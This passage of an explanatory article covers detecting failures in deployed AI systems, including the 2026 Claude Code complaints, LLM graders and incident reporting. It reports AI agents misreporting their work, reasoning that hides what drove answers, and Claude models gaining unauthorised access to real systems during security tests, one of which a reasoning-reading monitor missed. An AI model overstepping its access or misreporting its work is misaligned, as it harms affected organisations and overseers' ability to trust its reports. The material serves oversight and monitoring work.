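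All these counts are clustered by user, and one heavy user can produce hundreds of turns. Ren and Ahn split their users into random halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. The halves differed only in which users they contained, but a test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. A test that grouped turns by user and used recalibrated thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. With 1,136 users, however, that test could reliably detect a rise in repeated requests only if the rise was at least about 18 percentage points.

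An operator also has to know who wrote each message. Agents can start other agents and write their prompts, and METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that these prompts may look the same as human ones. A spot check of 100 messages from METR's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. Still, an operator who automates half of all prompts would probably see fewer complaints per prompt even if the agent had not improved.

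### When the grader changes

The shop can also grade a random sample of sessions. Human graders are slow and expensive, so operators often use a second language model instead, and the results then depend on that model as well.

Ren and Ahn had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same sample. Opus flagged 53 cases of overclaiming and Sonnet flagged 15. An operator who switched from Sonnet to Opus from one month to the next would therefore see flagged cases more than triple, even if the agent had not changed. The two models agreed much better on narrow questions, such as whether an answer reached a conclusion. Ren and Ahn therefore asked them narrow yes-or-no questions and used fixed rules to turn the answers into a verdict on each session. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the models was 0.81 with this method and 0.63 when they were asked for the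 verdict directly.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. To save money, Ren and Ahn first gave the grader only the beginning and end of long answers, which for the longest reports was about 6% of the text. From those excerpts, 18 of 20 reports appeared free of contradictions. When the grader read the same reports in full, it found only one without contradictions.

A single grader can also drift when its provider updates it. Suppose 4% of the assistant's replies are bad, and the grader catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It then flags 3.2% + 0.96%, or about 4.2%, of all replies. If an update makes it wrongly flag 2% of good replies, the total rises to 5.1%, and the shop's assistant seems to be getting worse even though its replies haven't changed. An update that made the grader more lenient would hide a real decline. Li's experiments with monitoring tests, described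 earlier, dealt with this kind of change in a grading model.

The best protection against changes in the automated grader is to keep a few hundred old sessions that people have graded and have the grader mark them again every week. The sessions never change, so a shift in their grades must come from the grader. Marking them twice on the same day shows how much of the shift is random. Before switching to a new grader, the operator should run both on the same month of sessions to measure how much the switch alone changes the results.

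### The Claude Code complaints of early 2026

The best-documented attempt by users to detect a decline from session records concerns Claude Code. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on GitHub on 2 April 2026 that drew on 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning text and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents an analysis with the same counts. Claude itself wrote the analysis from the user's records of four software projects.

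The central measure was the number of files Claude read for each edit it made.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

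The analysis attributed the decline to shorter reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March, the reasoning text disappeared from the user's records because of a setting called redact-thinking. Each reasoning block still had an encrypted signature, whose length had closely tracked that of the text while the text was visible. From the signature lengths, benvanik estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and to about 600 after the text disappeared.

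Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the setting only hid the reasoning from the interface and didn't reduce it. He added that Claude's analysis of records without reasoning text might not have accounted for the hidden reasoning. But he named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. On 3 March, the default effort level dropped to medium.

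Another user then sent five sessions. Cherny reported that the turns in which Claude made things up contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested temporarily switching adaptive thinking off. One person on the forum reported a huge improvement from this, but the user who sent the sessions still got poor results.

On 23 April, Anthropic published its postmortem, which traced the complaints to three changes. (It dates the effort change to 4 March, a day later than Cherny did.)

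| In effect | Change | Why Anthropic didn't catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | Weeks of testing showed no decline |

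The bug came from a change meant to reduce processing. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, but it did so on every later turn too, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the Anthropic post, said he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

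Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its public explanation also changed. Executives had initially said that the company made the changes to reduce delays and in response to feedback about usage (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

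The postmortem gives 7 April as the end of the effort change, but VentureBeat found that the changelog entry for that day covered only certain groups, such as business customers and people paying per use. Anyone comparing sessions before and after that date would therefore have to separate them by account type.

### Judging the user analysis

The analysis found a real change in behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports a rival theory, that people had simply got used to the tool and noticed its flaws more. That could explain more interruptions, but it can't explain why Claude read fewer files. (Fewer reads are not an error in themselves, of course, and the analysis had no independent measure of whether the code was right.)

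Its explanation is much weaker, as the weekly figures show.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Records begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, 9 February |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort, 4 March; reasoning text starts to disappear, 5 March |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Reasoning text completely hidden, 12 March |
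| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning-deletion bug, 26 March |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Records end on 1 April |

Most of the fall from 6.3 had happened by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the reasoning text began to disappear, so hiding the text can't have caused it, whether or not one believes Cherny. The same dates also rule out all three changes in Anthropic's postmortem as causes of the February drop. Medium effort could have contributed to the smaller decline in March. The deletion bug left no clear step in the figures, and the word limit came after the records ended. InfoQ writes that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, which is fair except for the timing.

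Adaptive thinking fits the February date best. It arrived together with a new model, though, so the records can't separate the two.

The user's work was changing as well. The analysis counts 1,498 requests to Claude in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold increase. That is probably too high, because its other figures imply far more activity in February. For the first two weeks, it lists 72 edits to unread files. These were 6.2% of all edits, and edits were 7.1% of all tool calls, so there were about 16,400 tool calls, or 1,200 a day. The same calculation gives about 4,700 a day for the next period, 6,100 a day for 8 to 23 March, and 1,400 a day for the rest. The growth was closer to fivefold, but it began in mid-February, when reading also dropped.

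In the last nine days, activity was almost back to its original level, but the ratio of reads to edits was still 2.0 or lower. This is good evidence that the volume of work doesn't fully explain the decline in reading per edit. A change in the kind of work is harder to rule out, because the user had gone from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project to sometimes running ten or more across ten projects, and some projects may need less reading.

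The baseline is the worst problem. Claude had deleted the user's January logs, so the "good" period was only two weeks long and contained about 7% of the tool calls. Within those two weeks, the ratio fell 71%, from 21.8 to 6.3. The decline that the analysis calls a regression was nearly the same size, 70%, from 6.6 to 2.0. The 21.8 figure covers only three days, but the earlier drop shows how much the ratio could change without a complaint from the user.

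The phrase detector provides almost no evidence of decline. This script searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue?" and, when it found one, forced Claude to keep working. It was triggered 173 times between 8 and 25 March and, according to the analysis, never before then. But the user wrote the script in response to those incidents and added each phrase after Claude had used it, so the list would be expected to match more messages in March. A fairer test would be to fix the list first, then apply it to February's sessions and to later sessions that hadn't supplied any of the phrases.

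A small experiment would have been more convincing than the records of 234,760 tool calls. The user could have switched adaptive thinking on or off at random for each new session and compared the two groups after two weeks. The comparison would have been fair even if the workload changed during that time.

Some of the other public evidence was weaker. VentureBeat describes a widely shared benchmark result in which Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%.

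### Overlapping faults at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode earlier, in August and early September 2025, when three faults in its infrastructure overlapped, according to its postmortem from that time.

- **Misrouting**, the bug mentioned earlier that sent Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and the share of affected requests rose from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September.
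- **Corrupted output** began on 25 August. A faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so an English question could get an answer with Thai characters in it. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Faulty word selection** also dates from 25 August. New code exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had been masking the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. They rolled back the new code for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

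Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong word in the middle of a task may not change whether the task succeeds. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company didn't run them continuously on the systems its customers were using.

Even in the worst hour, the average success rate would have been a poor way to detect the misrouting. Suppose misrouting cut the share of successful tasks from 80% to 60%. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate would drop by only 3.2 points, and an evaluation would need about 2,000 tasks to detect that. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take about 65 tasks from each.

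Individual users could be affected far more than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. So some people complained loudly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Engineers might have understood the complaints better if they could have read the affected sessions, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on its live systems, and tools for investigating reports while preserving users' privacy.

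OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that found several small problems but no single large one. The team linked each piece of feedback to the exact hardware that had handled the session. It also modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version and other factors. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

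OpenAI's investigation missed a further regression, which *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) traces to a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025. The regression was still present when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October, and johnzfitch reported it the following January, with a way to reproduce it. This is the finder's own account, but it is a good reason not to treat an investigation that finds no major cause as proof that none exists.

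### Letting a model read the records

Reading thousands of sessions by hand is impractical, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did.

The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quoted evidence supported each one, and kept 16,118. In the rejected cases, the first pass had often flagged something the developer didn't mind, or attributed events to the agent that the log didn't show. Two human experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. An operator who added this second pass halfway through the year would see problems appear to fall by nearly half.

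The model was less reliable at explaining the episodes. Its labels matched the experts' final judgement 82% of the time on average, but only 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts often disagreed on those questions too, choosing the same cause in 65% of cases and the same severity in 71% before they discussed them. The method also can't find a failure that the developer repaired without mentioning it, or never noticed.

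Finding the exact step where an agent went wrong is harder still. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of failed tasks and asked them to identify the first step that caused the failure. The table compares their best result from simply asking a model with the result from *FALAT* (2026), a method built for this task that used older models.

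| Records | Asking a current model | *FALAT* |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 9 steps on average | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 46% |
| Long, 29 steps on average | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 29% |

Zheng and colleagues' percentages come from only 63 short and 28 long records, so chance alone could move the figure for long records by about 9 points. Identifying which of several agents working together was responsible was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so correctly in 82% of the long records.

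Failures are much easier to trace when logs include what each agent received as well as what it produced. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and context. With the complete records, an automated method found the decisive step in 30% of cases and the responsible agent in 66%. With only the agents' outputs, it found them in 17% and 54%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised its success rate at finding the decisive step to 33%. An operator who logs only replies to save storage therefore loses much of the information an investigator needs.

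The symptom can also appear long after the cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. An analyst who starts from the first error message may be looking much too late in the run.

These accuracies are too low to establish what went wrong in any one session, but the model's verdicts can still be useful for finding patterns. If a model attributes 60 of 100 failed sessions to the refund tool this month, up from 20 of 100 last month, the shop should look at the tool, even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong. It should then read a sample of those sessions and replay some of them, because the model may tend to attribute failures to whichever tool appears last.

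### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the output

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can leave out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions, confirming that the models had used them, and then checking whether the written reasoning mentioned them. According to a passage quoted in the discussion below bcherny's reply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

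If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses a refund and its reasoning doesn't mention the customer's nationality, that is weak evidence that nationality played no part. A reason that does appear is a useful lead, but it still needs testing. To test whether nationality mattered, the shop can change it in the record, run the request many times, and see whether the refusals stop.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between a model's internal activity and its written answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, as it processed the short failure records. The classifier picked the right step 48% of the time, while the model's written answer was right at most 14% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result suggests that a model can hold relevant information that doesn't appear in its written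 answer.

The text in the log may not be the original reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked through stored Claude Code sessions and found a 600-character signature with no text. According to the documentation McCanna cites, Anthropic normally returns a summary, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. So in the 2026 complaints, the visible text that benvanik used to calibrate the signatures may have been a summary.

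The amount of reasoning is probably more useful to monitor than its content. Cherny could see that certain turns had no reasoning, which was a more specific clue than anything in the user's analysis. Five sessions from one dissatisfied user are too few to tell how often good answers also lack reasoning, but an operator who can see how much reasoning each turn had could easily check.

Tool calls are much better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. Tang and colleagues found that 23% of their episodes involved an agent misreporting its work, for example by claiming success too early. If an agent writes that all tests passed, a reviewer can check the tool log for whether it ran them and whether they passed.

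## What late detection misses and what can still be corrected

Most of the methods described so far detect failures only after the decisions have taken effect. By then, some of the harm cannot be undone, and the operator has to find and correct the rest.

### Harm before the alarm

In the running example, the alarm comes on day 68, after 60 days of label delay and about 8 days of testing. By then the model has made 34,000 decisions and got 1,700 of them wrong. About 1,360 of those errors would have happened anyway, and the failure caused the other 340:

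extra errors = extra errors a day × (label delay + detection delay) = 5 × (60 + 8) = 340

Halving the label delay would prevent 150 errors, compared with 20 for halving the detection delay. A team that already has a reasonable test should therefore focus on getting labels sooner. Each day it spends deciding how to respond to an alarm adds another 5 errors.

One way to detect failure sooner is to test before all the labels arrive. Suppose about two thirds of fraud reports arrive within 30 days, as they do at Ant International. The shop could then compare payments that are 30 days old with earlier payments at the same age. The CUSUM would need about 12 days instead of 8, because it would have fewer errors to count, but the alarm would come on day 42 and prevent 130 errors.

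The label delay matters even more in a severe failure. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the CUSUM needs only a day of labels to detect it, but by then the model has made 1,830 extra errors (61 days × 30 a day). Proxy signals can sometimes give an earlier warning, but they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

The shop can also expose fewer decisions to a possible failure. Suppose the rise comes from a new model version, and the shop gives that version a tenth of its payments at first. Labels accumulate at a tenth of the speed, so the test takes about 80 days and the alarm comes on day 140. But the new version adds one error every two days, so the total by the alarm is 70 extra errors instead of 340.

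Later detection is good enough when the operator can reverse a wrong decision or pay for the damage. If all 340 extra errors are stolen parcels worth €184 each, the shop loses about €63,000. A hospital can't make up for 340 missed cases of sepsis with money. Where one wrong decision does permanent damage, the safeguard has to work before the decision takes effect. A person can approve each case, or the operator can set a waiting period in which the person affected can object.

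### Failures too rare to count

Suppose one decision in 100,000 is a disaster, such as approving a €50,000 order from a thief. If the rate of such failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After n decisions without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For the shop, with its 500 decisions a day:

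| Days without a failure | Decisions | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 365 | 182,500 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 600 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A failure with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 appears once every 200 days on average, but there is a 16% chance that a whole year passes without one. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the shop has to wait 600 days, plus the label delay. Detecting that the rate has doubled would take about five years.

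The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that future decisions resemble past ones. A fault that occurs only on 29 February can cause no failures for almost four years and then affect every customer on the same day. For failures this rare, the operator learns more by creating the conditions that might trigger them than by waiting.

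### Failure from the first day

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find benefit fraud. Its failure is a well-documented example of one with no period of good performance to compare against. MiDAS was rule-based, not a trained model, but it posed the same monitoring problem.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review covered about 22,000 cases if it is the source of the figure in the title of Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

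A control chart using the system's first months as its baseline would have treated a 93% error rate as normal. A small audit would have exposed the failure almost immediately, because if 93% of findings are wrong, ten cases chosen at random will almost certainly include at least six wrong ones.

The failure came to light much more slowly. In February 2016, more than two years after the launch, the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. In April the auditor added that during 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. The agency had therefore reduced the number of appeals, whose outcomes eventually revealed the problem.

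The state then reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70%, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports. The 92% reversal rate among appeals was thus higher than the rate among people who hadn't appealed, as one would expect if people with strong cases appeal more often. (The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough.)

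Counting from October 2013 also understates the damage. When MiDAS went online, it searched six years of old claims for fraud, so its errors may affect claims from as far back as 2007, according to Michigan Public (2017). An automated system can apply a new fault to years of past cases in a single run.

By December 2016 the state had refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people, or about $2,100 each. In August 2017, after the wider review, it announced refunds of $20.8 million (Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017)). According to an interim report from May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency owed money in only 13% of reversed cases, because it had often not collected the penalty. In 5% of the reversals there had been no overpayment, so the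 finding of fraud could not have been correct.

Refunds also don't undo all the harm. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer in the dispute, told Michigan Public that some people had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they hadn't committed.

### Responding to an alarm

The first step is to confirm the alarm. The shop's CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 560 days, so if real failures of this size occur once every two years, slightly more than half of all alarms are false. The analyst should first look for simple explanations, such as duplicate labels or a bank that now reports disputes faster. The next week of labels then provides a new test. It should contain about 140 errors at the old rate or 175 at the new one, and the count typically varies by about 12 by chance. If the failure is real, a week's wait allows about 35 extra errors, so the shop should take precautions that are easy to take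 and reverse while it waits.

Such precautions are easiest when the shop knows which slice is failing. In the earlier example, all the extra errors came from one card issuer with 25 payments a day. At five minutes each, staff can check those by hand in about two hours a day while the model handles the rest. Withdrawing the whole model makes sense only if the replacement is better. If the shop's old fraud rules got 7% of payments wrong, going back to them would add 10 errors a day. Before changing anything, the shop should save a copy of the failing model, its settings and its data pipeline, or it may never be able to prove the cause.

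Next, the shop searches the log for everyone the fault may have affected. The slice alarm comes about 64 days after the failure begins. By then the issuer has had 1,600 payments, and the model has got about 384 of them wrong. Only about 100 of those payments have labels, so a search for known errors would miss most of the affected people. The shop has to select cases by their shared cause, the missing card country.

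Locating the slice also makes the review practical. At five minutes a case, checking the issuer's 1,600 payments takes about 130 hours, while checking all 32,000 from the period would take about 2,700. The shop should still check a few hundred payments outside the slice. About 8 errors in 200 would match the baseline, but 20 would mean the fault has probably spread further than the shop thought.

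The shop can then restore the missing country, run the 1,600 payments through the model again, and have a person review those whose decision changes. The repaired model still makes some mistakes, so its new decision shouldn't automatically replace the old one. Ideally, the reviewer should judge each payment before seeing the original decision, which could influence their judgment.

Not every wrong decision can still be put right:

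| Wrong decision | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|
| Approved a stolen card, parcel not yet sent | Stop the parcel and refund the payment |
| Approved a stolen card, parcel delivered | Refund the cardholder before a dispute arrives |
| Blocked an honest customer | Apologise and accept the order, if the customer still wants it |
| Refused a loan | Reconsider the application, though the applicant may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere |

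The shop has to go through the bank to reach the holder of a stolen card, because the contact details on the order are the thief's. It also has to correct any copies of the wrong decision, such as a fraud flag sent to other shops or a record used to train its next model.

The operator should contact the affected people itself, tell them what went wrong, and correct the decision without requiring an application. In Michigan, the wider review reversed 44,000 findings, all against people who had never appealed, so waiting for appeals would have left those findings in place.

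### Reporting under Article 73

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
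- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of laws protecting individuals that harms people in several countries) | 2 days |
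| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for instance when it gets no answer within 24 hours.

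These deadlines don't shorten the label delay. If a lender's model failed on the same schedule as the shop's issuer slice, the alarm would come on day 64. A report filed 15 days later would meet the deadline, even though it came 79 days after the first harmful decision. Article 73 also doesn't specify when a statistical alarm counts as awareness of an incident.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system that should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". But the definition of a serious incident mostly fits single, severe events. Several hundred wrongly refused loans might not qualify unless, for example, they amount to unlawful discrimination. The final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in summer 2026.

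It is unclear when Article 73 starts to bind providers. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The 2026 amendment didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. So Article 73, like Article 72, formally applies already but probably binds few providers, if any, before December 2027. On the stricter reading in Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*, the duty has applied to some of the products in Annex I since August 2026, and providers of those products would be wise to prepare for that reading.

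A system like MiDAS would fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act if it counted as AI and a European authority used it to reclaim benefits. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and a purely rule-based system may not meet that definition.

### Searching old records for missed failures

Once an operator knows about one failure, it can search its stored records for similar ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

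Anthropic gave more detail in an assessment in September. It had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

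Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a good check, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The check is weaker still if the people who designed the search had those incidents in mind. The first scan also couldn't find misconduct that involved no internet access.

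The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts searched. That rate is almost no help in predicting how the models behave when they have both an instruction to attack and an accidental internet connection, because very few transcripts combined the two. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

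Replays can also show that a good outcome in the log was luck. One model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real. Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. A search that counted only completed harm would have counted the original run as evidence of safety.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. A search that relies on an AI reviewer could make the same mistake, so the operator should also have the reviewer assess some records from the actions alone.

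### Hindsight error

After a failure, people usually find early signs of it in the log. Suppose the shop's failing issuer had five errors on the first labelled day, when one is usual. Those five errors look like a missed warning to someone who already knows about the failure.

But with 200 slices to watch, chance alone produces a count like that about once every two days.

The analyst can check whether a sign was usable by turning it into a fixed rule and running it over the whole log. The rule "investigate any slice with five errors in a day" would raise about 200 false alarms a year. Suppose the rule "investigate when most of an issuer's payments lack a card country" would have raised two alarms in a year, one of them for this failure. The second rule would be a usable warning, and the shop should adopt it.

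Even this comparison slightly favors the second rule, because the analyst chose the card country after learning that it was the cause. Nobody knew beforehand which field would go missing, so a fairer test applies the same rule to every field and every issuer and counts all the alarms. Checking for missing fields is still worthwhile if it raises one alarm a week, but it wouldn't have helped if it raises thirty a day.

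The same caution applies to tests before release. Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The gap is obvious in hindsight, but it was then one of many untested combinations. The company has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

### Testing monitors with injected faults

An operator can avoid hindsight error by adding known faults to old logs and measuring how quickly its monitors find them. The procedure has five steps:

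1. Choose a period when the model worked well and all the labels have arrived.
2. Choose a fault, its strength and its starting date.
3. Change the records as the fault would have changed them.
4. Run the monitor day by day, hiding each label until the day it would have arrived.
5. Repeat with many starting dates and random choices, then run the monitor without a fault to count false alarms.

The table shows the average delay the shop should expect for each of four faults, according to the calculations used for its monitors. The delays are counted from when the first labels arrive, so the real alarm would come 60 days later than the table shows.

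| Injected fault | CUSUM on all payments | Daily slice count, alarm at 8 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate rises from 4% to 5% in every slice | 8 days | About 250 days |
| One issuer's error rate rises from 4% to 24% | 8 days | 4 days |
| One issuer's error rate rises from 4% to 8% | About 125 days | About 5 years |
| Model wrongly blocks 5 more customers a day | No detection | No detection |

The first two rows show why the shop needs both monitors. The third row shows the gap the sixty-day slice counts are meant to close.

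The result in the last row depends on injecting the fault correctly. Wrongful blocks never get a label, so an analyst who marks five more blocked payments a day as wrong gives the monitor information it would not have in practice. The CUSUM would then seem to detect the fault in eight days.

For a fuller test, which faults in the data pipeline need, the shop can delete the card country from one issuer's old requests and rerun them through the pipeline and the model. This tests the input checks as well as the error counts. The model will now approve some payments it originally blocked, and the shop doesn't know which of those were fraud. It has to estimate this from their scores, which makes the measured delay less certain.

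The number of repetitions limits what the test can prove. If the monitor finds the fault in all 50 independent runs, it could still miss up to about 6% of such faults, by the rule of three. Injected faults are also usually cleaner than real ones, which may come and go or affect only some servers. The test also covers only faults that somebody thought of. The designer will tend to choose faults that the monitor was built to catch, so a colleague should choose them, preferably from the shop's past incidents and those that other companies have published.
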